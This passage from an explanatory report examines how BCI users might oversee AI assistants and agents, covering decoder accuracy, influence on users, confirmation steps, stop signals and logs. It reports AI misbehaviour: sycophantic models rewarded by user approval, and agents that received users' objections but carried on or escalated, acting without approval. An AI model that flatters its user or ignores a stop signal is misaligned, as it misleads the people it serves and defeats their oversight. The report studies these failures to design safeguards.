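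Newer results are better but preliminary. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that researchers at the University of California, Davis, raised intelligibility to 94% by reanalysing their data, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. Outside experts said the system still needed real-time testing. The team also enabled a 58-year-old former singer with ALS to sing a musical scale, which a text-only system can't do.

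In a preprint comparison on sentences the decoder had not seen before, *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), which produces speech without decoding text, had a word error rate of 47.2%. Systems that decoded text first and used a 125,000-word language model had a rate of 22.9%, or 20.6% when a large language model rescored the candidates. The researchers had only 5.2 hours of recordings from one person, so more data might narrow the difference.

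Direct synthesis also removes the chance to check a sentence before anyone hears it. The latest version of Harrell's text system took a median of 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, which he could then correct before having it read aloud. With an instantaneous voice, he would hear a mistake at the same time as everyone else, much as people do when they misspeak. To give an agent an order, he would also need software to recognise the words in the synthetic speech, which would normally reintroduce a language model.

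## Can the assistant change what its user wants or decides?

The woman whose assistant wrote that she was lonely could compare the draft with what she had meant to say. That check fails if the assistant has also changed what she wants to say. Nobody seems to have studied this in people who use a BCI with a language model. The closest evidence comes from an older implant that only gave advice and from people typing on ordinary computers.

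### An implant that warned of seizures

Cook, O'Brien and colleagues tested an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely (*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, 2013). They recruited adults in Melbourne who had two to twelve disabling seizures a month despite medication, and fifteen received the device. Its maker, the Seattle company NeuroVista, funded the trial. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a handheld device. Software learned which patterns preceded each person's seizures. The handheld device then showed a red light for high risk, white for moderate risk and blue for low risk, according to NeuroNews' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans*.

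The researchers switched on the warnings only for the ten of fifteen people whose algorithm caught more than 65% of seizures in testing. A device that barely passed would miss about one seizure in three. Four months after surgery, the researchers found no significant change in their measures of clinical benefit.

Some patients nevertheless felt that their lives had changed. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen, five of them in person for about an hour each. Four said the device gave them more confidence. One of them felt able to play cricket, and another could bake and shower without fear. A fifth patient ignored the warnings and "kept on doing my own thing". The sixth said the device made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed.

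Christine Kenneally's 2021 article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how one of the patients, Rita Leggett, used the warnings. The first time the red light came on, she was at the hairdresser and had time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever the light appeared, early enough for it to work, and stopped having seizures. She said of the device, "We became one." She appears to be the patient who told Gilbert and colleagues that the device "became me".

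The device mostly gave Leggett ordinary good advice. She presumably wanted to go out safely long before the operation, and her decisions changed because the warnings gave her the information to do so. But the patient who said the device became her also said that "nothing could stop me", which is a claim about herself rather than her seizures. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a distorted view of her own abilities, but acknowledge that interviews can't show whether such feelings are accurate. A BMJ blog post discusses whether the device had become part of Leggett's mind, and also gives a more cautious interpretation, that some of her abilities depended heavily on it.

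Hannah Galvin, a former dancer, had the same implant and hated it. It flashed and beeped almost constantly because she was having more than 100 small seizures a day. Neither she nor her doctors had known about the seizures, and she assumed the device was broken. She told the news agency AFP that it felt as if "there's somebody in my head and it's not me" (Gulf News, *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*). Her account closely resembles that of the patient who became depressed. That patient had spent years pretending her epilepsy didn't exist, and Gilbert and colleagues think the constant alerts conflicted with how she saw herself.

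NeuroVista ran out of money, and in 2013 surgeons removed Leggett's device. Six years later, she wept when Kenneally asked about it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), based on six years of interviews with one participant, reports lasting trauma after the removal and calls it the first known case of its kind. Galvin was relieved to be rid of hers, but the experience had shaken her confidence. She no longer wanted to leave home, and doctors soon prescribed antidepressants.

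*The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) describes a newer case, in which a quadriplegic patient in a clinical trial used a BCI for control instead of warnings. Gilbert reports that long use can make people see themselves as part of the system, which may strengthen their sense of control but also risks over-reliance and "borderline addiction". The source is a conference abstract about one person.

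Six interviews can show that a reaction is possible and what it feels like, which a questionnaire might have missed, but not how common it is. One distressed patient in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%, and even that range assumes a random sample. The six were the patients Frederic Gilbert managed to find, and he told Kenneally that in trials like this he sometimes stops hearing from people who had poor results. He reached Leggett two years after she had lost the device, so her grief may have affected her memory of living with it. The interviews also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having fewer seizures, since someone whose seizures stopped because of a new drug might also say she had found herself.

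### Another attempt when the brain signal looks dissatisfied

The designers of the seizure implant could check it against whether a seizure occurred. There is no comparable test of whether a picture or a draft message is good enough, so designers may rely on the user's own reaction.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built a system that uses EEG to detect whether a user is satisfied with an AI-generated image. Ten healthy volunteers each completed 130 trials. In each trial, they read a prompt (for example, a request for seven ice cubes and three coins), looked at an image that a model had generated from it, and pressed a button to indicate whether they were satisfied. The best decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied responses with 80.68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used brain activity from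 before the button press and was most accurate with activity from one to two seconds before.

In the full system, the decoder estimates after each image whether the viewer is satisfied. If not, a second model compares the image with the prompt, rewrites the prompt and requests a new image, up to five times. The EEG supplies only a yes or a no, so the second model has to guess what to change.

Five people then judged the results from seven image generators. The share of images they found satisfactory rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, depending on the generator, and their average ratings rose by 0.1 to 0.7 on a five-point scale. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, the share rose from 65% to 92%.

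It is unclear how much of this gain came from the brain signal. Even if rewriting the prompt achieved nothing, and each new GPT-4o image had the same 65% chance of satisfying the viewer, a decoder that was right 80% of the time would raise the share of satisfying final images to about 88%, because it would usually stop at a good image and reject a bad one. For the weakest generator, Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation predicts a rise from 3% to about 10%. The actual figure was 28%, so rewriting probably helped as well, but a model can rewrite prompts without EEG. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. Comparing them with images from a version that retried at random, or always used all five attempts, would have shown what the EEG added.

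Participants also rated each image twice, and the study excluded trials in which the two answers differed. This is sensible when training a decoder, since an undecided person gives it no clear answer to learn. The 80.68% therefore applies to people who had made up their minds, not to the undecided people an assistant has the most room to influence.

### How a system could learn to please

The image system doesn't learn from its users, because its models stay fixed and each prompt starts afresh. The worry is about a later version that engineers train to produce whatever the decoder scores as satisfaction.

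Suppose a user asks her assistant whether a message to her sister is too harsh, and it is. In this invented example, she is satisfied 40% of the time when the assistant answers "yes, soften it" and 80% of the time when it answers "no, it's fine". A system rewarded for her satisfaction will learn to answer "no". A decoder that detects satisfaction with only 80% accuracy would slow this learning but still favour flattery, because it would register satisfaction after 68% of the flattering answers and 44% of the honest ones.

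Chatbots already show this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In a preprint later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

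Brain signals could make the problem worse. Someone who dislikes an honest answer can think it over and give it a thumbs-up anyway, but she can't take back her first reaction if the system has already recorded it. But giving a brain signal takes a paralysed user almost no effort, and it might reveal dissatisfaction that she would be too polite or too tired to report, which is useful if the system then asks her what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will adapt to a user's internal state "as intent emerges", though an assistant that acts on an intention before it has fully formed may help determine what the user ends up intending. They also encourage other researchers to consider what automated preference alignment does to human agency.

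### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan proposes a name for one way this could go wrong. "Neuroadaptive overfitting" occurs when an assistance layer keeps adapting to its user in a way that improves a short-term measure while something the user cares about in the long run gets worse. In symbols:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is the short-term measure, such as speed or how quickly the user accepts a draft. G is a lasting goal that the user or a clinician chose in advance, and Δ is the change as the assistance adapts. The term combines sycophancy with overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on other data.

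Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman with a speech BCI uses an assistant that drafts her replies and learns from how readily she accepts them. At the start she accepts 60% of drafts at the first offer. The assistant learns that she hesitates over refusals and quickly approves anything friendly, so its drafts grow more agreeable. After three months she accepts 85% at the first offer, so P has risen by 25 points. At the start she also chose a lasting goal, that her messages should express what she means. To check this, a researcher shows her a sample of her messages the day after she sent them. She says that 90% were what she meant in the first week, but only 70% after three months, so G has fallen by 20 points. Every measure on the company's dashboard has improved, although she has accepted several visits she didn't want.

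Nagarajan separates this from over-assistance, in which the help is too strong but doesn't adapt, and from over-reliance, in which the fault lies in how the user responds to the help. The same woman could end up with the same messages in each case:

| | The assistant's drafts | Her checking | Messages that said what she meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroadaptive overfitting | grow more agreeable | stays the same | 90%, falling to 70% |
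| Over-assistance | too agreeable from the first day | stays the same | 70% throughout |
| Over-reliance | stay the same | becomes careless | 90%, falling to 70% |

Researchers could distinguish the first case from the last by restoring the first week's version of the assistant. If 90% of her messages again match what she means, the assistant's adaptation caused the decline. If the figure stays at 70%, she has probably stopped reading the drafts carefully. Both may happen together, since an assistant that is nearly always agreeable gives her little reason to read closely.

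Nobody has measured whether, or how often, this happens in BCIs. The definition also covers only messages that drift away from the woman's goals, not changes in the goals themselves. She may, for example, come to enjoy company after three months of visitors and tell the researcher that the friendly replies were just what she meant. G would not fall, and the study would find no problem. If her chosen goal had been to keep her evenings free, G would fall, even though she no longer minds the visitors. Whether the assistant harmed her then depends on how she came to change her mind, which neither number measures.

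### Opinions that follow the autocomplete

Experiments with ordinary keyboards show that writing suggestions can change people's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side. The participants' answers to a survey afterwards also leaned that way.

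Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two more experiments in 2026, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues. Biased autocomplete again shifted people's stated attitudes towards its position, and most of them did not notice the bias or its effect. The autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes more than similar content shown as plain text, so exposure to new arguments can't fully explain the effect. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

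Experiments have also found that AI can influence people's political views and writing style. In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans discuss political topics and a public budget with chatbots, some of which had a partisan slant. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own party's. The same year, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied 118 people from India and the United States and found that AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Nobody had set up the assistant to favour American writing, so a model can influence its users without anyone intending it.

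The basic finding probably carries over to BCI users, since an implant doesn't make anyone immune to suggestion, but the effect could be larger or smaller. Someone who finds typing exhausting will accept more suggestions and may use the same assistant for nearly everything she says, which would tend to increase the effect. The participants in these experiments used theirs for only one short task. But if autocomplete persuades people because they feel they are writing the argument themselves, picking a finished reply from a list might persuade them less. Someone who has spent years having others finish her sentences may also be unusually alert to words that aren't hers. All of this is conjecture until researchers run the experiment with BCI users. They would also need to follow people for months, because a survey straight after the task can't show whether an opinion lasts.

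### When is influence objectionable?

The people and things we rely on shape what we want. Doctors talk patients into operations, friends pass on their taste in music, and a person who buys a bicycle may start to prefer flat routes. An assistant that had no influence on its user's decisions would be useless as an adviser. AI can also change minds for the better. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Few people would object to this, because the chatbot argued from evidence that participants could check and reject.

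So influence in itself can't be the objection. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the "nudge", required that people be able to avoid one with little effort or expense. A suggested sentence is at most a nudge to a healthy person, who can delete it in a second, but it comes much closer to deciding for a BCI user who would need ten minutes to replace it. Even if the designers treated both users identically, they may still owe the BCI user a faster way to reject suggestions.

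It also matters whose purposes the influence serves. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that AI models which interpret brain signals in real time could steer people's choices to benefit third parties, before those people are aware of any influence. This is a warning about what such systems might do. But the aim needn't be sinister. A company that merely wants people to keep using its assistant has a reason to reward whatever pleases them. (Legal limits on manipulation are a separate matter.)

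A common test of an assistant's influence is whether the user would accept it if she knew about it. This works well when her values have stayed the same. If the assistant has changed them, her approval may be a result of that change, and an assistant skilled enough at changing what people want would always pass. Asking her before the adaptation begins avoids this problem, but she is entitled to change her mind later. A reasonable compromise would be to record what she wants at the start and ask again every few months, without the assistant drafting her answers. If her answers change, she could look at how the assistant's suggestions changed over the same period and decide whether she objects. Nagarajan's remedy, slowing the assistance when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, would not catch a slow drift across hundreds of low-stakes messages.

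Influence can also do harm without being manipulative. Galvin's implant gave her accurate information, openly and for her own safety, but it still made her miserable. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing such implants to people who already struggle with how they see their illness, at least until more is known. Refusing Galvin the implant would have spared her a great deal of distress, but it would also have let doctors decide how much she could know about her own brain.

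## How can users check, correct and stop the system?

Asking a user every few months what she wants may catch a slow drift in her goals, but it won't prevent single mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person. Those need safeguards that act before a command, while an agent is carrying it out, or soon afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers who work with AI agents already use all of these: they set controls in advance, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it live and review its work at the end. Developers do this with a keyboard and a mouse, whereas a BCI user may have to do it with a few slow and unreliable selections.

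### An imagined password

A speech BCI that runs all day could turn private thoughts into commands. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people. Silently imagining words produced similar but weaker activity than trying to say them, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some inner speech. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to use words, a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

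To keep such thoughts out of the output, the team tried a password. The system produced no text until it detected the imagined phrase "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because few people would think it by accident. One participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, imagined 40 sentences twice each, once after the password and once without it. In 79 of the 80 trials, the system correctly produced text after the password or produced none without it.

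That is a good result for a first test, but half the trials contained the password, and the researchers had built the language model to expect it half the time. In daily life, a person may think in words hundreds of times for every command she gives. Even if all 40 trials without the password went right, the true false-unlocking rate could still be 7%, or 14 unwanted activations in 200 stretches of silent thought. The password also doesn't help the system decode the command that follows. After unlocking, the decoder got 43% of words wrong with a vocabulary of only 50, so an agent would almost never have received a ten-word command intact.

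Other people's speech might also unlock such a system. Kunz and colleagues were right 92% of the time when they used signals from the same part of the brain to tell which of seven words one participant was hearing. The password test didn't include a visitor saying the phrase aloud, and visitors are quite likely to say "Hey Neuralink".

A system can also accept only attempted speech. An earlier paper, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, cited evidence that imagined speech appears only weakly in speech-motor areas, which would make it easy to separate from attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues found more overlap, but they also found a difference in overall activity between trying to speak and imagining it, even in a man who can move only his eyes. When they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, it ignored nearly all inner speech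 and still decoded attempted speech about as well as before, though they tested this only on recorded data. However, attempting to speak is tiring, and the participants who tried both preferred inner speech. A user may reasonably choose the password because it takes less effort, even if it is less safe.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Users can also restrict the agent before they give it any commands. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that browse the web, runs the agent in a sealed-off computing environment, lets users edit the plan before the agent starts, and requires their approval for actions that can't be reversed (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

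A BCI user could limit the agent to spending at most $50 a day and writing to twelve named people, and bar it from deleting anything. She could set these limits once, with help and plenty of time, and they would then apply without any brain signals from her. They also work when she hasn't noticed a mistake. If Karen isn't among the twelve, the agent can't send her the draft meant for Maren, whatever the decoder and language model produce.

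The payment or email system has to enforce the limits on an agent, because the agent can misread or ignore an instruction not to overspend. Users also need a way to raise these limits, for example when someone is stranded at night and the $60 taxi fare home is above her spending cap. But if she can raise the cap with an ordinary decoded command, a misread command can raise it too. A short delay, or approval through a second device, would make that less likely.

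### Confirming a thousand commands

Most designs also include a step where the user confirms the system's interpretation. Suppose the screen shows each decoded command with a yes/no prompt, the decoder misreads 100 out of 1,000 commands, and it decodes yes/no answers with 95% accuracy.

If the user notices every misreading, she answers "no" 100 times. The decoder misreads five of those answers as "yes", so five wrong commands run. She also answers "yes" to the 900 correct commands, and the decoder misreads 45 of those answers as "no", so she has to repeat those 45 commands.

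Now suppose she notices only 70 of the 100 misreadings. Of the 70 she rejects, three or four run anyway. She approves the other 30, and the decoder passes on 28 or 29 of those approvals. In total, about 32 wrong commands run, more than six times as many as before, although the decoder is just as accurate.

In general, if the decoder misreads M commands, the user notices a share n of them, and the system decodes yes/no answers with accuracy a, then

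wrong commands that run = M × [n(1 − a) + (1 − n)a]

The table applies this to the same 100 misreadings.

| Misreadings the user notices | Yes/no accuracy 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34 wrong commands run | 32 | 30 |
| 90% | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| *Correct commands to repeat* | *90* | *45* | *0* |

For a user who notices 70% of misreadings, a perfect yes/no decoder would prevent only two of the 32 mistakes. Noticing every misreading would prevent 27, even with her current decoder. Better yes/no decoding is still worth having because it saves her from repeating correct commands. Requiring two decoded yeses for every command would help little, because 27 wrong commands would still run and she would have to repeat 88 correct ones.

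### How well people check agents

Nobody seems to have measured how many misreadings BCI users notice when confirming commands to an agent, but several recent studies have tested people using ordinary computers. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices.

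In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Users who check an agent's work by reading its log can therefore miss mistakes in both the work and the log.

The researchers then tried other displays. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, twelve more people found errors faster with a display based on these findings. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

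Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects. They felt confident anyway because they had run generic checks, which couldn't have revealed the problem. Some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Dhanorkar found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct, which would lead them to miss these defects.

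Hidden defects also occur outside experiments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, describes one at Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests. Its agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, which blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

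These studies had small samples, and none of the participants depended on a BCI. Someone who relies on an agent for every message may check more carefully, though each check will take her more effort. The results suggest that designers should make hidden mistakes visible wherever they can. Before a payment, for instance, software separate from the agent could compare the account number with the one the user paid last time and show a warning if it has changed. The warning would be much easier to notice than one wrong digit in a summary that otherwise looks correct.

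### The overworked supervisor

These checks take effort, which a BCI is supposed to save. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that checking can turn users into supervisors, and add that sorting out one plausible falsehood may take several rounds of questions through an interface that carries very little information.

They reply that better models drawing on reliable context will make fewer mistakes, and that agents can flag their own uncertainty. They add that the system can learn from each correction, so the user needs to make fewer later.

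Better models would help, but people check a system less when it usually gets things right. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people before their experiment, and one described checking an AI tool's work at first, then deciding that it did a good job and no longer paying attention. Suppose a better decoder cuts the misreadings in the earlier example from 100 to 50, but the user trusts it more and notices 40% of them instead of 70%. About 30 wrong commands would still run, almost as many as before.

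The second reply works only for mistakes that the agent can detect. If a language model replaces "Maren" with "Karen" with high confidence, the agent will not signal any uncertainty. Learning from corrections has a similar limit. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, so a system that treats silence as approval will learn the mistakes they miss as correct.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the systems differed in how well their uncertainty estimates matched their mistakes. For a BCI user, that gap would mean almost 100 extra checks in every 1,000 tasks,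 so developers should report the amount of review needed alongside accuracy.

The objection is strongest against a system that asks the user to confirm every command. It is much weaker if the system asks only about the few commands that could do real harm, so the user can save her attention for those.

### Fast, guarded or slow

Nagarajan proposes a rule for choosing which commands to question, intended partly as a protection against neuroadaptive overfitting. The "Slow-Fast" rule is

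m = π(E, U, S, F, G)

Here m is the mode of assistance (fast, guarded or slow), and π is the policy that selects it. E is the strength of the decoder's evidence, U is the uncertainty (including signs that the signal has changed since training), S is what is at stake, F is the user's state, such as fatigue, and G is the goals the user or a clinician has chosen. In fast mode, the system goes ahead. In guarded mode, it might show its confidence, offer alternatives or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode, it asks for explicit confirmation, declines to act, or returns control to the user.

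Suppose a user tells her agent to text her sister that she is running late. The signal is clear and a mistake would be easy to correct, so the system sends the message. If the signal doesn't make clear who the recipient is, the system switches to guarded mode and shows her two names to choose from. A bank transfer goes to slow mode even when the signal is clear, and the user has to approve the payee and the amount separately.

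Nagarajan doesn't say how to weigh the five inputs. One simple way is for the system to ask whenever the expected time lost to a mistake exceeds the time a question takes. Suppose a question takes five seconds and a misdirected text takes a minute to put right. At a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is 1.2 seconds, so the system should send the text without asking. At 10%, the expected loss is six seconds, so it should ask. If recovering a misdirected transfer takes ten hours, the expected loss is twelve minutes at a 2% chance of error and 36 seconds even at 0.1%, so the system should always ask before making a transfer.

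Fatigue is harder to account for because a tired user has a greater need for fast help and fewer questions, but her signals are probably less reliable and she is more likely to approve something without reading it. The system could accept a somewhat higher risk for the text message and offer to wait until morning for the transfer.

The Slow-Fast rule also depends on software judging the evidence and the stakes correctly. The software could treat "Yes, go ahead" as harmless when it is a reply to an estate agent who has asked whether to sell the house. And if the system measures its evidence after the language model has chosen "Karen", the name will look certain even if it is wrong. Using the decoder's score from before that step as well would be safer. Nagarajan presents the rule as a framework for others to test, without thresholds or an experiment.

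### Objections the brain makes by itself

When people notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, their brains produce an error-related potential. On the scalp it appears as a brief negative dip followed by a positive peak, usually within half a second. If software could detect it reliably, a user could object to an agent's action without making a selection.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, tested this with an industrial robot called Baxter. A person in an EEG cap sat facing the robot and only had to watch. A light showed which of two objects was the right one. Baxter chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right in the live sessions, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. The software analysed the next 0.8 seconds of EEG, and if it detected an error potential, the arm switched to the other object. The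 participants had not trained for the task, and the software learned from 50 trials at the start of each session.

In a later analysis of live sessions with four people, the software classified 64% of trials correctly, compared with 56% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A robot that ignored the EEG would have done slightly better, since its first choice was right about 70% of the time. The software did worse partly because the researchers tuned it to catch errors even if that meant more false alarms. The results were more promising for a second, larger error potential, which people produced when the software misread their first response and the arm went to the wrong object. The software could identify these second responses with 74% accuracy overall, and 87% when the robot had switched away from a correct choice. The team found this in recordings and didn't use the second signal to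 control the robot.

Results since then vary widely. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) reviewed 13 articles and found average detection accuracies from 54% to 87%. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, which used error potentials to teach a robot what a person's gestures meant, reports 91% to 92% on a measure that gives errors and correct actions equal weight. The paper notes that correcting a robot this way works only when there are two choices. If one of two objects is wrong, the other must be right, but an error signal wouldn't tell an agent which of 200 other actions the user wanted.

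The experiments in the review all took place in laboratories, mostly with robots that made mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. An agent worth using would make far fewer mistakes, so a much larger share of a detector's stops would be needless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 5% are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of errors stops 40 of the 50 wrong actions. If it also gives a false alarm on 10% of correct actions, it stops 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 stops, 70% are needless. With the same detector and a robot that errs in 30% of trials, only 23% of stops would be needless. If just 1% of the agent's actions were wrong, the figure would be 93%.

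An automatic objection is therefore a poor reason to cancel an action, but it could usefully prompt the system to pause and ask the user. In the 5% example, the user would answer 135 questions instead of 1,000. If the system decoded yes/no answers with 95% accuracy, it would cancel 38 of the 50 wrong actions and only about five correct ones.

Implants may give fewer false alarms. In 2018 Nir Even-Chen and colleagues analysed recordings from two people with electrodes in the motor cortex who had been selecting targets with a cursor. They could detect 70% to 85% of errors while mistaking no more than 3% of successful selections for errors. At that 3% rate, about 42% of the stops in the same example would be unnecessary. This analysis also used old recordings, so the detection was not tested live.

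Neither kind of detector helps if the user hasn't noticed the mistake, because there is no error response to detect. The software also has to be able to identify when the user notices. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed a switch to Baxter's arm so that the software could detect exactly when the arm began to move, but a user reading an agent's summary might realise only at the third line that the date is wrong. Achanccaray and colleagues report that heavy mental workload and boredom both weaken the response, and someone supervising an agent all day is likely to experience both.

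### When "stop" goes through the same decoder

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that the decoder's mistakes are independent, meaning that a misread command doesn't change the chance that the next signal will get through. But if a loose electrode garbles a command, it may also garble the "stop" that follows.

In the earlier example, the decoder misreads 100 of 1,000 commands. Suppose the user notices every misreading and tries to stop it, with a stop signal that works 95% of the time. If the signal's failures are unrelated to the misreadings, five wrong commands go ahead. If the signal always works when the decoder is working well but fails for half of the misread commands, it still works 95% of the time across all 1,000 commands, but 50 wrong commands go ahead. The same problem affects "yes" and "no" if the user answers through the decoder that misread her command. A single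 accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers should report how often the stop signal works just after a command has been misread.

Error potentials, the brain's responses to mistakes, aren't an independent check if they come from the same electrodes as the user's commands. *An adaptive brain actuated system for augmenting rehabilitation* describes a system that reads both the user's command to open or close a hand and her reaction to mistakes from one EEG headset. If the headset slips, she may lose both. For someone with an implant, an EEG cap would be a partly separate channel, though few people would want to wear one all day.

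A better stop signal would avoid the brain recording, and the options depend on what the user can still move. One of Kunz's four participants could write on a tablet, and another could speak quietly and make slow movements with her wrist and fingers. Both could probably press a large button. A third had no useful movement in his arms or legs but could make sounds, which might trigger a sound detector. The fourth breathed with a ventilator and could move only his eyes. He could signal a stop by looking at a marked corner of the screen for two seconds, which an eye tracker would detect.

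An experiment by Achanccaray and colleagues suggests that a second channel can make up for much of EEG's unreliability. A robot chose where to drill, and a human supervisor could correct it using EEG and hand gestures, which sensors detected from the arm muscles. The robot ended up at the right target 97.3% of the time, although error detection from EEG averaged only about 54%. Only two or three people tested each component, and the method requires working arm muscles.

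A person who cannot move at all can signal "stop" only through the implant. Electrodes in a second brain region would help if a wire broke, but drowsiness would affect both regions. The system could instead stop at each important step unless it receives a "go" signal, so that a missed signal would be safe. But if the decoder recognises "go" 95% of the time, a task with ten such steps has only a 60% chance of finishing without a needless pause. A caregiver with a stop button is simpler, but this only works if the caregiver is in the room and the user is willing to give someone else that power.

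An agent may carry on even after it receives a stop signal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined cases in which people recognised a problem but failed to regain control. Among the agents with less autonomy, the most common reason, in 25 of 42 cases, was that the agent received the user's objection but carried on or escalated. In other incidents, agents completed consequential actions without pausing for approval, before anyone could intervene. The study collected incidents that had already gone wrong, so its figures don't show how often agents behave like this. But they are a good reason why the stop signal should go to the software that runs the agent, rather than to the agent as another message to interpret. That software can cut off the agent's access to the browser, the bank and the robot arm.

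Designers also need to decide what happens after the user stops the system. A robot arm that loses power while holding a cup of hot tea may drop it in the user's lap, so the arm should stop moving but keep its grip. An agent stopped halfway through changing an appointment may have cancelled the old one without booking the new one, so the screen should show which steps are complete and offer to finish the task or reverse those steps.

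### Undo and logs

When a mistake gets past every other safeguard, the user may still be able to reverse it. A calendar entry is easy to delete, but a message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. A delay can make some actions reversible for a while. Email programs often hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", which is long enough for someone with a mouse. But if a BCI user's highlight takes eight seconds to move through a menu, and she needs two selections to reach "undo", she could need 16 seconds, or longer if she misses a click. The delay should depend on how fast she is and how much harm the action could do. Holding a text for 30 seconds is a small nuisance, and a payment to a new account may be worth holding until the next day.

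Mistakes become harder to undo as the agent builds on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes errors that an agent reuses in later steps from effects in the outside world that remain after the system has restored its earlier state. If an agent books a taxi for the wrong day and then tells the user's sister and the hospital the wrong date, cancelling the taxi reverses only the first of three actions. A useful undo button would list all three and draft corrections to the sister and the hospital.

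To check the system, users need a log of what happened, taken from the services the agent used as well as from the agent. In the pizza order, only the shop's cart showed that an item was missing. For a BCI user, the log should also record the decoder's leading alternatives, the text the language model produced and the answer the user gave when asked to confirm. If a draft went to Karen by mistake, the user could see whether the decoder got the name wrong, the language model replaced it, or the agent picked the wrong contact, since each fault needs a different repair.

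Few people will read a long log, and random checks find rare mistakes slowly. If 3% of an agent's actions are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 46% chance of including a mistake, and a sample of about 100 has a 95% chance. Users would spend their time better checking a short list of payments, deletions and messages to new people. The log should also record every attempt to stop the agent and how long each one took to work. Some users will rarely need to stop the agent, so they should test the stop signal from time to time on a harmless task.

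## Who else has power over the system, and who answers for harm?

A BCI joined to an AI assistant usually has at least two suppliers, one for the implant and one for the AI model, and both keep control over their products after the surgery. Spending limits and stop signals protect the user from mistakes the system makes while working as designed, but not from the companies that can change the design.

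### What the suppliers control

| What the supplier controls | What it can change | What would limit that power |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the decoder and the AI model | which words and actions come out of the same brain signal | advance notice and a way back to the previous version |
| The default assistant | which company's software receives the user's commands | a choice of assistant that the user can make through the BCI |
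| Neural data | who trains on the recordings and whether the user gets a copy | separate consent for each use, and a right to export and delete |
| Continued support | whether the system works at all | money set aside for repairs and software if the company fails |

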